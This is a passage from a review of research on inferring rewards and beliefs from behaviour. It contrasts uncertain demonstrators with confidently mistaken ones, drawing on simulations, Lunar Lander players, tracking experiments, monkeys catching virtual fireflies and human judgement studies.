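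The two-stage method was given tasks with known rewards, and some of the gap probably comes from that extra information, so this comparison doesn't show that joint estimation is a bad algorithm. Such tasks are hard to get outside a simulation, because an experimenter who tells someone which door to reach can't make that the only thing they care about.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then tried their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with an assistant, in an order that varied between people. The nine possible positions of the landing site served as the training tasks.

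The program searched for physics under which the players' actions would have made sense, and found that a slower game than the real one fit best. The assistant used this inferred physics to estimate where a player expected a button press to take the lander, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

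This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs, since nobody knows what they believed about the physics. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't keep up would produce much the same data, because they would also play as if the game were slower and would also benefit from a slower lander. Consistent with this, players took only 18 actions a minute alone, compared with 84 when assisted, and the assistant cut the lander's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too much work.

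The study also didn't test whether the players were unsure. The program represented a player's beliefs as weights on 100 randomly drawn physics settings, but it averaged over the settings at every step and never updated the weights on evidence. The player it fitted was therefore in effect certain of one fixed mixture, rather than unsure which setting applied. An unsure player might have fired a thruster briefly to see what it did, and the study didn't look for this behavior.

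There is weak evidence that players' beliefs were fixed. When playing alone, people rated the statement "I improved over time" at only 3.08 on average, where 4 is neutral. This is consistent with players not revising their beliefs about the physics, although they could also have been unsure and bad at learning.

### How much a wrong model of the beliefs matters

Three later studies looked in more detail at demonstrators with false beliefs about the dynamics. Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrators with biases of adjustable strength, and two of these biases are false beliefs about the dynamics. Under the *illusion of control*, the demonstrator raises each true probability to a power n and rescales. If an action works with probability 0.8, a demonstrator with n = 2 thinks it works with probability 0.94. One with n = 0.1 thinks the probability is 0.53, and so believes their choice of action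 makes little difference. Under *optimism*, the demonstrator exaggerates the probability of outcomes they would like.

Each demonstrator acted in 20 random worlds of ten states, and the observer had to pick the true reward from 64 candidates. When the observer knew the demonstrator's bias, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational demonstrator. With 30 recorded steps, the most informative demonstrator was strongly optimistic, and the next most informative was the one with n = 0.1.

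The traveller at the bridge shows how this can happen. Suppose the bridge is open 20% of the time, the road is worth 6, and an open bridge is worth either 10 or 20. A traveller who knows the odds expects 2 or 4 from the bridge and takes the road in both cases, so we can't infer the value from their choice. A traveller who is sure the odds are 50% expects 5 or 10, so they take the road if an open bridge is worth 10 and the bridge if it is worth 20. We can infer the value from that one choice if we know about their mistake. Otherwise, neither value explains a trip to the bridge, and we have to put it down to noise.

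Chan and colleagues also tested observers who treated biased demonstrators as rational but noisy. These observers could end up further from the truth than if they had ignored the behavior and kept their prior. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than those who assumed noise.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an observer with a nearly correct model of the demonstrator can, in the worst case, infer a reward far from the true one. If actions are continuous, then for any set of recorded actions there is a demonstrator who behaves almost identically to the observer's model but whose true reward is far from the one the observer infers. They construct this demonstrator by changing the model's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

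Under an extra condition, they get a more encouraging result. Let D be the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's real choice probabilities and the ones the observer assumes. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ 2D / c

where c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. With c = 1 and D = 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is no more than about 0.2. Hong and colleagues apply this to false dynamics among other biases. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward, and this also held for a bias they had estimated from real players.

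The bound gets looser as c shrinks. If a traveller thinks the bridge is open with probability p, and the randomness of their choices is held fixed, c is proportional to p². Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore makes the bound a hundred times looser, and at p = 0 there is no bound. So the guarantee is weakest for a traveller who is nearly sure that something they would like is unavailable.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) returned to estimating the reward and the believed dynamics together, this time giving the observer a prior on how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. On simulated robots, their programs outperformed the best existing methods that learn from recorded data alone. But they found that the resulting policy is robust when the observer expects the demonstrator to be highly accurate. This helps with experts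 who are slightly wrong, but less with someone who has the buttons backward.

### A forager with the wrong rates

The simulated users so far were wrong about the dynamics but could see the current state, whereas Wu and colleagues simulated a foraging animal that can't. Their inverse rational control method assumes that the agent plans rationally in its own POMDP, whose parameters may be wrong. It estimates those parameters along with the agent's rewards and changing beliefs.

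In their foraging task, the animal moves between two boxes and a resting place in the middle. Food is worth 1 and resting in the middle is worth 0.2, while pressing a button to open a box takes away 0.3 and each move takes away 0.2. The animal is unsure where the food is but sure that food comes and goes faster than it does. For example, it thinks food appears in the second box with probability 0.15 per step, but the true probability is 0.1. It also thinks the colored lights on the boxes are slightly more informative than they are.

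The observer sees the lights, the animal's position, its actions and whether it finds food. It doesn't see the beliefs, so it uses *expectation-maximization*, a standard way to fit a model with hidden parts. It repeats two steps:

1. Take the current guess at the animal's rates and rewards, and work out how probable each sequence of beliefs is given what the animal saw and did.
2. Hold those probabilities fixed, and adjust the rates and rewards so that the recorded actions and belief changes become more likely.

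Each round makes the guess fit the record at least as well as before, but the process can get stuck on a guess that is better than similar guesses but not the best overall. Wu and colleagues also had to assume softmax choice, because if choices were perfectly optimal, a small change in a rate would usually leave them the same and occasionally change them abruptly, so the program would have no slope to follow.

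They ran this on 5,000 time steps from one simulated animal. The estimated rates and rewards were close to the true ones, and the estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the animal's real beliefs. As a further check, they used the estimates to simulate a second animal. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place, and waited about as long between button presses. They plot these results for a typical data set but give no error percentages, so it's hard to say how accurate the method is in general.

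According to a note to the plots, the agent expects food to appear faster and disappear more slowly, and a higher cost of pushing the button compensates for this. The note seems to describe how the estimated animal differs from the original, not how the original was mistaken about the world, since the original thought food disappeared faster than it really did. If so, the remaining errors are that the observer made the animal slightly too optimistic about food and slightly too reluctant to press the button, and these nearly cancelled out.

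An observer can tell these apart only if the animal presses at different times. The table covers the first box, ignoring the lights and anything that happens after the next press. It shows how likely the animal thinks food is, how likely food really is, and the button cost we would have to infer if we wrongly assumed that the animal knew the true rates.

| Steps since the animal emptied the box | Animal's probability of food | True probability | Button cost we would infer (truth: 0.30) |
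|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Very many | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

If the animal always came back after the same wait, some penalty for pressing the button would fully explain its behavior, and the observer could not detect its false beliefs. When the waits vary, no single penalty explains the behavior, so the observer can tell that the beliefs are wrong.

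Wu and colleagues meant the method for real animals doing the same task. It assumes that the observer sees everything the animal sees and that noise in the animal's senses is negligible. Both assumptions hold in the simulation but are harder to meet with real animals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers cases where the observer doesn't know how an agent's observations depend on the state.

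The other difficulty is that the simulated animal never changes its beliefs about the rates, even though for 5,000 steps it finds food less often than it expects on short waits and more often on long ones. Wu and colleagues didn't simulate an animal that was merely unsure of the rates. Such an animal would have had plenty of time to correct its estimates, so its behavior early in the record should differ from its behavior later.

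### Demonstrators who learn as they go

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who change their minds. The paper starts with a choice between two buttons. One gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The observer tries to infer which fruit the demonstrator prefers.

Suppose the demonstrator values the preferred fruit at 1 and the other at −1, with β = 1. A demonstrator who already knows the odds presses the better button 88% of the time when ε = 0 and 60% of the time when ε = 0.4. When ε = 0.5, the buttons do the same thing, so the presses contain no information about which fruit the demonstrator prefers.

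Suppose a learner starts with no idea what the buttons do, presses one at random, and takes the result at face value. They press the same button again with probability 0.73 if they got the fruit they like, and with probability 0.27 if they didn't. The observer can see which fruit came out, so the second press is informative for any ε. At ε = 0.5 the first result is pure luck, but the learner's mistaken belief that it depended on the button makes their second press reveal a preference that a well-informed person's presses would not.

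Giles and Chan found the same in a world they designed so that four different rewards would produce the same fixed behavior. The observer learned nothing about which reward was right, even from 500 recorded attempts by a demonstrator who knew the dynamics. When the demonstrator was a learner with β = 5, the observer became practically certain of the correct reward. Watching a learner avoids some of the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe for fixed patterns of choice, because the observer also sees how the demonstrator responds to each reward they receive.

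They then tested what happens when the observer is wrong about whether the demonstrator is learning. They used a five-by-five grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 25 possible pairs, and the true pair had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 recorded attempts, an observer who treated a learner as fixed, or a fixed demonstrator as a learner, still gave the true pair a probability barely above 4%.

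These are averages over 150 runs. Where the average is low, the observer had probably seen enough data to become confident of a wrong answer in most runs, rather than remaining unsure.

The observer did worst on the earliest attempts, when a learner behaves least like an expert, and improved as the learner's behavior stabilized. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Knowing that the demonstrator is learning seems to matter more than knowing exactly how they learn. In another test, the observer knew that the demonstrator was learning but assumed the wrong value for a setting of the learning rule, which ranged from 0 to 1. When the true value was 0.5, the observer still gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value up to 0.8.

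But these learners keep only one estimate of each action's value, with no record of how sure they are of it, and explore only because softmax choice is noisy, so they aren't belief-state planners. If one of them is offered the lever that might always work or might never work, its estimates for pulling and not pulling both start at zero, so it pulls with probability 0.5, whether it has one pull left or a hundred. A belief-state planner like Ana is more willing to try the lever when she has more pulls left. Giles and Chan show the damage from ignoring learning, which may differ from the damage from ignoring deliberate information-seeking.

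### A detour to the light

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, studied an agent that takes a detour to see better. Their observer has less information than Wu's. It sees where the agent goes, but not what the agent perceives or which commands it sends to its muscles or motors.

The agent's next position depends on its belief, which the observer can't see, but the position and belief together depend only on their values one step earlier. So for any guess at the agent's costs and perception, the observer can keep a running probability distribution over the agent's belief. At each step, it uses this distribution to predict the agent's next position, then updates the distribution after seeing where the agent went. The product of the probabilities of all the observed moves measures how well the guess fits,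 and the program then adjusts the guess to improve the fit. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats the dynamics as approximately linear around the observed path and the beliefs as Gaussian.

Straub and colleagues tested this method on four tasks, with 100 combinations of true parameters per task and 50 recorded paths per combination. They compared it with a standard method that doesn't model what the agent can't see. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

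| Task | With a model of the agent's belief | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These figures combine errors in the estimates of the agent's costs and of the noise in its senses and movements. The standard method is especially bad at estimating the noise, so the table probably overstates how much better the new method is at inferring what the agent wants.

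In the *light-dark task*, an agent in a room has to end up at a target, but it sees its own position poorly in the dark. The error in its observed position has a standard deviation of σ times its horizontal distance from a light. With σ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 at a distance of 5 and 0.2 at a distance of 1. An agent that accounts for this error when planning first walks to the light to find out where it is, then walks back to the target.

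The agent may also like the light for its own sake. Straub and colleagues represent this by adding c times the squared horizontal distance from the light to the agent's cost at every step. When c = 0, the agent has no such preference. An observer who sees the detour has to decide whether it comes from poor vision (large σ) or a taste for light (large c). This is the same problem as deciding whether someone who phones ahead is unsure about the bridge or enjoys phone calls, except that σ and c vary continuously.

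They simulated 100 paths from an agent with σ = 0.2 and c = 0. Their method recovered values close to both. The standard method found the target but got σ wrong, and explained the detour as a liking for the lit side of the room. An observer who took that result at face value would keep leading the agent to the light even after giving it good eyesight. (In the acknowledgements, they thank an anonymous reviewer for having guessed that their method couldn't handle information-seeking.)

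The new method did less well in a larger test in the appendix. Across 100 combinations of true values, it estimated σ fairly accurately, while the standard method failed completely. But the two methods estimated c about equally well, and the standard method was better at finding the target. In this test, modelling the agent's uncertainty greatly helped the observer infer the agent's eyesight but did little to help it infer the agent's preferences. The true values of c ranged from 0.01 to 1, so the test left out agents with no liking for light, for which falsely inferring one would be most misleading.

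Another simulation in the appendix may explain part of this. Adding a liking for light hardly changed the path of an agent that already went to the light to see better. Straub and colleagues also simulated an agent that ignores its own uncertainty when planning, and it went to the light only if it liked being there. We could distinguish an agent that goes to the light for information from one that likes the light by giving both perfect vision everywhere. The first would then go straight to the target, while the second would still make the detour.

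The agents in these tests also had accurate beliefs about how well they could see. An agent with excellent eyesight that was *certain* it saw badly in the dark would take the same detour without needing to. Another limit is that the Gaussian approximation can't represent a belief with two separate peaks, such as being sure that a bridge is either permanently open or permanently closed.

### The missing comparison

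None of these studies compares an uncertain demonstrator with a confidently mistaken one on the same data.

| Study | What the demonstrator is unsure of | What the demonstrator is wrong about | What the observer's model competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Nothing | What the buttons do | Correct beliefs, or joint estimation |
| Wu and colleagues | Where the food is | How fast food comes and goes | Nothing |
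| Giles and Chan | Nothing it keeps track of | The value of each action, at first | A demonstrator who already knows the dynamics |
| Straub and colleagues | The current state | Nothing | A model with no hidden state |

Wu and colleagues test no rival model, and the joint estimation that Reddy and colleagues tried allows the same kind of false belief as their own method. The other rivals in the table all assume a better-informed demonstrator, so beating them shows only that some departure from full knowledge matters. We can't tell from these results whether a model of the other kind of demonstrator, uncertain or confidently mistaken, would have done just as well.

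More recent work hasn't filled the gap. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) don't model the demonstrator. They train a program to predict rewards directly from behavior, using many examples of behavior paired with the true reward. It inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations of simulated robot tasks about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, the training examples have to come from the same mix of demonstrators as the new demonstrations. Suppose half the travellers who took the road in the training data were unsure whether the bridge was open and valued an open bridge at 10, while the other half knew it was open and valued it at 4. For the next traveller who takes the road, the program will predict the average, 7, which is wrong for both kinds. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards for several interacting agents but leaves inferring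 each agent's beliefs jointly with its reward to future work.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. It would simulate both kinds of demonstrator with the same rewards, fit both models to each record, and report how often the comparison selects the right model and how far off the inferred reward is when it selects the wrong one. The observer mustn't know the reward in advance, because that would make the test far too easy.

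Suppose pulling the lever has a reward of −0.3, a success adds 1, and the demonstrator pulls once, fails, and then refuses nine times. Ana started out thinking the lever would either always work or never work, while Ben is sure it works at random half the time. If the observer knows these rewards and β = 5, the record favors Ana by more than 20,000 to 1, because Ben should have kept pulling. If the observer doesn't know how much the demonstrator values a success, the refusals could also mean that Ben doesn't want what the lever gives. They then fit him as well as they fit Ana, and only the first pull still counts against him, so the odds fall to about 5 to 1. It would take four separate levers with the same pattern to raise the odds above 400 to 1.

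## Laboratory tasks: fitting beliefs and costs to people and animals

In a laboratory task, the experimenter knows exactly how the stimulus behaves and therefore which beliefs about it would be correct. The experimenter still has to infer what the person believes and how much effort the person thinks the task is worth.

In a 2022 study, Straub and colleagues reanalyzed tracking data from three people who had used a mouse to follow a blurry blob as it moved randomly across a noisy screen. The aim was to measure how precisely people see position. The three had also taken a conventional test, in which they made many separate choices between two brief presentations of the blob. Estimates of their perceptual uncertainty (the typical error in where they saw the blob) were far higher in an earlier analysis of the tracking data than in the conventional test.

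Suppose Ana is following a dot that takes random steps of variance 1, and she sees it with noise of variance 2. Her best estimate lags the dot by one step on average. To save effort, she moves the cursor only halfway to her estimate each time, which adds another step of lag. An observer who ignores effort and matches the total lag of two steps will infer a noise variance of 6 instead of 2, and so overestimate her typical visual error by a factor of about 1.7.

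### Four models of someone following a blob

Straub and colleagues fitted four models. Each contains the one before it as a special case.

| Model | What it adds | What the observer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | A best guess at where the target is, which stands in for the cursor | Error in seeing the target |
| Optimal actor | A hand that moves the cursor | Error in seeing the cursor, and variability of movement |
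| Bounded actor | Effort | How much the person minds large movements |
| Subjective actor | The person's own assumptions about how the target moves | The believed size of its random steps, and of random changes in its velocity |

In all four models, the person is unsure where the target is. In the first three, the person knows the rule by which it moves. In the fourth, the subjective actor, the person is sure of a rule that may be false.

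They first tested the models on simulated trackers. With two minutes of tracking, the 95% interval for perceptual uncertainty ran on average from 20% below the true value to 30% above it. When they simulated bounded and subjective actors, the comparison identified the right model every time. The two simpler models overestimated perceptual uncertainty, as the observer did with Ana.

For the real data, they scored each model by how well it should predict new trials, so that a model wouldn't win just by having more parameters. They then converted the scores into Akaike weights, which add up to 1 across the models. The subjective actor got a weight above 0.98 for each of the three people. The fit suggested that two of them expected the target to have a velocity, which it didn't, while the third person's estimate was close to zero. Their estimates of the size of the target's random steps were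 also too large in some cases and too small in others.

A weight of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 against the other three models combined. The most relevant of these is the bounded actor, which includes effort and variable movement but has correct beliefs. However, the models treat the noise as independent from one screen frame to the next, 60 times a second. Straub and colleagues warn that this may inflate the scores, though they don't expect it to favor any particular model. If the recording held only a quarter of the information the models assume, the odds would shrink to less than 3 to 1.

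The subjective actor also brought the tracking results closer to those of the conventional test. For the five easiest blobs to see, the ideal observer's estimate of people's perceptual uncertainty was 3.46 times the conventional measure, while the subjective actor's was 2.39 times. Part of the simpler model's estimate therefore reflected something other than poor eyesight. Straub and colleagues credit the improvement to movement variability and effort. False beliefs may have contributed too, but comparing the first model with the last can't show how much.

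The figure of 2.39 is still well above 1, so something is missing. For the faintest blob, the figure was 4.40 even with the subjective actor. Straub and colleagues suggest people may give up following a target they can barely see, or the visual system may combine information over a longer time when contrast is low. Conventional tests also disagree with one another, so the figure needn't be exactly 1.

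### What a fitted velocity belief could mean

The main evidence that people believe the target has a velocity is how their movements relate to the target's over time, including any overshoot. But the subjective actor model includes only the target's position and velocity and the cursor's position, and gives the hand no momentum. If someone's arm carries the mouse slightly too far, the model may fit this most easily with a false belief about the target. Straub and colleagues say the mismatch could have sensory or cognitive causes, or come from limits on planning.

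The study also does not consider a person who is *unsure* whether the target has a velocity and learns as they go. We could look for such a person by fitting early and late trials separately. Their believed velocity would shrink toward zero, while a confidently mistaken person's would stay the same. We couldn't look for people experimenting deliberately, because in this linear-Gaussian task no cursor movement teaches the person anything about the target.

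A second dataset came from three people who tracked a target with a finger. It had five blocks, and the target's random steps differed in size from block to block. This is a stronger test, because someone with correct beliefs should respond to the change. If Ana knows that the variance of the steps has risen from 1 to 4, the fraction by which she corrects her estimate at each step should rise from 0.50 to 0.73. If she still believes it is 1, the fraction stays at 0.50. (Someone who always believes half the true variance would still look like a person with correct beliefs and worse eyesight.)

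The subjective actor fitted best for two of the three people. The bounded actor with accurate beliefs did better for the third, so the subjective actor's extra parameters evidently don't guarantee a better fit. When Straub and colleagues fitted the models to four blocks and predicted the fifth, the results also supported the subjective actor. It was also the preferred model in a third dataset, in which one person, two macaques and a marmoset followed moving patterns with their eyes.

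These samples are tiny. Thousands of recorded movements can tell us a lot about one person but little about people in general. Even if a model fits best for all three people tested, the usual 5% test can't rule out that it fits best for only 37% of the population.

### Catching fireflies

Tracking a blob involves no planning beyond staying close to it. In the firefly task, a target flashes briefly on the ground in virtual reality, and a monkey or person steers toward it with a joystick. There are no landmarks, so the player has to keep track of how far they have gone by watching the ground texture stream past, which gives a noisy sense of speed. They get a reward if they stop close enough to the hidden target.

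*Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* (2022) recorded three monkeys over 82 sessions of this task. In one example session, the distance at which the monkey stopped rose by only 0.90 meters for each extra meter to the target. There are at least three ways to explain this:

- The monkey is unsure how far away the firefly was, so it leans toward the average distance. If that average is 2.5 meters, it stops at 1.15 meters for a target at 1 meter and at 3.85 for a target at 4.
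- It is sure that it moves about 11% faster than it does, so it stops at 0.9 and 3.6 meters.
- It knows where it is, but thinks the last part of a long trip isn't worth the effort.

An uncertain monkey should overshoot nearby targets, while one that overestimates its speed should fall short of all targets. A monkey that avoids effort is harder to distinguish from one that overestimates its speed, because both stop early.

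Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, set out to estimate beliefs and costs together in this task. Their method extends the one that Wu and colleagues used on a simulated forager. That method needed to know what the animal saw. This one doesn't, and it also handles smooth movement. It works in three steps:

1. Train a neural network to play well under many combinations of beliefs and costs, with the combination as one of its inputs. This produces a whole family of players, each rational by its own lights.
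2. Guess a combination for the animal. Generate 50 versions of what it might have seen on each trip, work out what it would have believed, and calculate how probable its actual steering was.
3. Adjust the guess to make the steering more probable, and repeat.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on a simulated player with known beliefs and costs. From 500 trips, they recovered values close to the true ones. They could not compare it with another method because none existed for tasks of this kind.

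In an earlier version under the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) acknowledge that inferring rewards and dynamics together works only if the model is constrained enough. They also note that the best-fitting player is rational by construction. A good fit to a real animal therefore doesn't show that the animal belongs to the model family. If the animal has a kind of false belief that the family omits, the fitting program will account for its effects by adjusting other parameters, and effort is an obvious candidate.

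### Real monkeys and real people

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reported the first application to real animals. The fitted model reproduced the monkeys' behavior. One of the two main results is that when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, a monkey changes how much weight it puts on what it sees. This is some evidence against a confidently mistaken animal, because a monkey certain of how the joystick worked would have no reason to change the weight. The monkey could have been unsure from the start, or sure until the joystick surprised it and it dropped its old model.

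The other result, that the monkey values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side, may reflect a preference or a belief about difficulty. Suppose the monkey expects to reach 80% of the targets ahead and 60% of those to the side, and values both equally. An observer who assumes it expects 80% for both will conclude that it values side targets only three quarters as much. Leaving the firefly lit throughout the trip would help distinguish the two explanations. The monkey could then reach nearly every target, so a difference caused by doubt about success should mostly disappear, while a real preference should remain.

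Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, fitted the method to 14 autistic people and 25 neurotypical people. (Both papers describe themselves as the first to apply the method to experimental data.) The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. The fits suggested that they underestimated how fast they were turning and that the effort of moving the joystick bothered them less. People who underestimate how fast they are turning will tend to turn too far, which is consistent with the curved paths.

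But no single parameter clearly separated the two groups, because the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. The separation improved when Chen and colleagues analyzed all the parameters together and accounted for how their errors were related. For example, if a subject's low estimate of turning speed and a low cost of turning explain the data equally well, both parameters may be very uncertain even though some combination of them is precise. Two groups can then differ clearly in that combination, but we still won't know whether they differ in what they believe or in what they dislike.

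Chen and colleagues found that the belief about turning contributed most to the separation, but that ranking is only suggestive. The model has about ten parameters and the study had 39 people, so a line chosen to separate the groups would do better than chance even on random numbers. They drew the line to visualize the result and don't report how well it classifies people left out of the fit.

### Looking for beliefs in the brain

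If beliefs inferred from behavior are real, we might hope to find them in brain activity. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) sets out a way to look for them, but both its behavioral and "neural" data came from simulated agents. Pitkow, who helped develop the method, describes how the team trained an artificial neural network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behavior, and then found those beliefs in the network's internal activity. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, he says that the inference becomes more credible if the modelled beliefs and the brain's representation of them change together.

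Such a match would support the idea that an animal tracks something like a belief, but it would be a weak test of whether the belief is false. The simulated forager in the earlier work by Wu and colleagues was wrong about how fast food came and went. Yet if we ignore the colored lights, the probability it assigned to food being there has a correlation of 0.99 with the true probability over the first ten steps after it empties the first box. A brain signal that followed one would follow the other almost as well. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the true rates and see whether the signal adjusts.

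In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. They used a similar task, but not inverse rational control. The monkeys walked between two boxes 120 centimeters apart and pressed a button to collect any food that had become available. The researchers decoded from the brain activity how long the animal had been waiting and how much food the box had recently given compared with the other one. These decoded estimates predicted the animal's next choice better than the true values did, as we would expect if it acts on its own imperfect estimates. But the same brain area also helps prepare movements, so part of the advantage may come from activity related to the choice itself.

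We can learn more from the monkeys' behavior about whether they were uncertain or confidently mistaken. A box refilled after 10, 15, 25 or 30 seconds on average, and the average could change without warning. The refill times were memoryless, so the expected time until a box refilled was the same however long it had been empty. A monkey that was sure of the schedule would therefore have no reason to wait longer after finding a box empty than after finding it full. An unsure monkey would have a reason, because an empty box is evidence of a longer average refill time. Finding a box empty after a 4-second wait is 1.3 times as likely if the average is 30 seconds as if it is 10, and after a 20-second wait it is 3.8 times as likely.

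The monkeys behaved like the second kind. After a short wait that failed, their next wait was 10% longer than waits that followed a reward. The increase was 28% after a medium wait that failed and 42% after a long one. They were also more likely to switch boxes after a long wait that failed. They reacted less to a failure when their recent record at the box was good, as they would with a stronger prior. These effects are hard to see in a single press, because a wait after a failure was longer than a wait after a reward at most 59% of the time. A monkey that simply slows down when disappointed, and is more disappointed after a long wait, would also behave in much the same way.

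### What a look costs

Checking often takes effort, and an observer who misjudges that effort will misjudge how sure someone is. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, review an experiment that measured this effort. People watched for a brief event that could happen at either of two places on a screen. Events typically lasted longer at one place than at the other, and people gradually learned to spend more time watching the place where they were shorter. Oddly, when the events were long and easy to catch, people got slightly worse with practice.

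In the best-fitting model, each switch of gaze had a cost equal to about 1.55% in the probability of catching the event. Once people had learned that the events lasted a long time, they looked back and forth less often and accepted a few more misses in return. An observer who ignored the cost of switching might conclude that they had become overconfident. With this cost included, the model predicted, without further adjustment, how performance would change with practice.

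Rothkopf and Hayhoe also describe a visual search in which people could make either one eye movement or two. When they had two, they often looked first at a place that was less likely to reveal the target immediately but allowed a better second look. A model that planned both looks together predicted people's eye movements better than one that chose the best next look each time. So people plan at least two looks ahead when gathering information.

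Two studies from 2026 address similar questions in freely moving monkeys. *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains* hid food across a grid with no cues, so the animals could learn where it was only by searching, and modelled how seeking information shapes their paths. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* independently varied the timing of rewards and the reliability of sensory cues in three macaques. The second design is promising for separating doubt from false beliefs, because a monkey that is wrong about the timing should stay wrong when the cues become clearer, unless the cues correct it. Its neural recordings are still to come.

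Inverse methods are much harder to apply to everyday behavior. Rothkopf and Hayhoe say that nobody has yet applied them to extended natural tasks, and that it's an open question whether they will scale. In a laboratory, the experimenter can list the few ways a subject might be wrong about a blob or a joystick, but someone making a sandwich could be wrong in too many ways to list.

Even in the laboratory, most of these studies check their inferences only against simulations or by how well the model fits. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* (2024) used a more direct check. The experimenters told some people which of two objectives to pursue, confirmed that their behavior revealed which one they had been given, and only then inferred the objectives of monkeys. The same approach could work for beliefs. In a tracking task, an experimenter could falsely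 tell half the participants that the target tends to keep moving in the same direction, tell the rest the truth, and test whether the subjective actor model recovers the difference in their beliefs.

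## Judgement experiments: how observers tell ignorance from false belief

People often guess what others want and believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In a judgement experiment, human observers watch a demonstrator act and then say what the demonstrator wanted, knew or was trying to find out. Researchers often compare their answers with those of a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer the same things from the demonstrator's actions.

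### What a detour gives away

Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people a cartoon of a student looking for lunch. The campus has two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food trucks may park. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, although no Mexican truck ever appears.

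We can see why with a little arithmetic. Let K, L and M be the values of the three meals to the student, and p his probability that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. Suppose that going to look takes 1 off the reward, whatever he then eats. If he plans to fall back on Korean food, looking is worth it when

p(M − K) > 1

His return shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese, so his ranking is Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. The condition also links his belief to his desire. If Mexican food is worth 4 more to him than Korean, p must be above 0.25. If p is 0.5, Mexican food must be worth at least 2 more. A student who knew where every truck was would have no reason to make the detour.

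The Bayesian model's estimates correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. But the condition sets only a lower limit on p. A student with p = 0.5 and one with p = 1 both walk to the far spot, see the wrong truck and turn back, so we can't tell from the detour whether a student was unsure or confidently mistaken.

A belief rating doesn't settle this either. Suppose an observer rates the student's belief that the Mexican truck is there at 0.75. They may think he was 75% sure, or they may think he was equally likely to have been certain or 50% sure. To find out which, we'd have to ask a second question, such as how likely it is that he had no doubt.

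Evans and colleagues ran into the same problem with their hungry walker. They drew a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, and asked people to explain one of two paths in their own words. Thirty-one people saw the walker set off toward the cafe but end up in a donut store, although the chain's other branch was closer to the start. Forty saw the walker take a detour past the noodle shop, which was closed, and eat at the cafe.

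People mostly offered three kinds of explanation: the diner had a false belief, preferred what they ended up with, or was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The model's three best explanations were the same for both paths, and false beliefs and preferences ranked above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people learned that the diner had accurate knowledge and also saw that the diner had chosen the cafe before. They rated temptation highest. This is what we'd expect if people look for another reason once a mistake is ruled out, though the extra evidence about the diner's tastes may also have contributed.

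The study doesn't test whether people recognise a demonstrator who knows they are unsure, because the model counts only confident mistakes as false beliefs. On the first path, the diner "doesn't know" that the nearer donut store is open. This sounds like ignorance, but in the model it means that the diner gives "open" a probability below 0.15. On the second path, the diner "falsely believes" that the noodle shop is open, which means a probability above 0.85. A diner who gives either shop a probability of 0.5 belongs to neither category.

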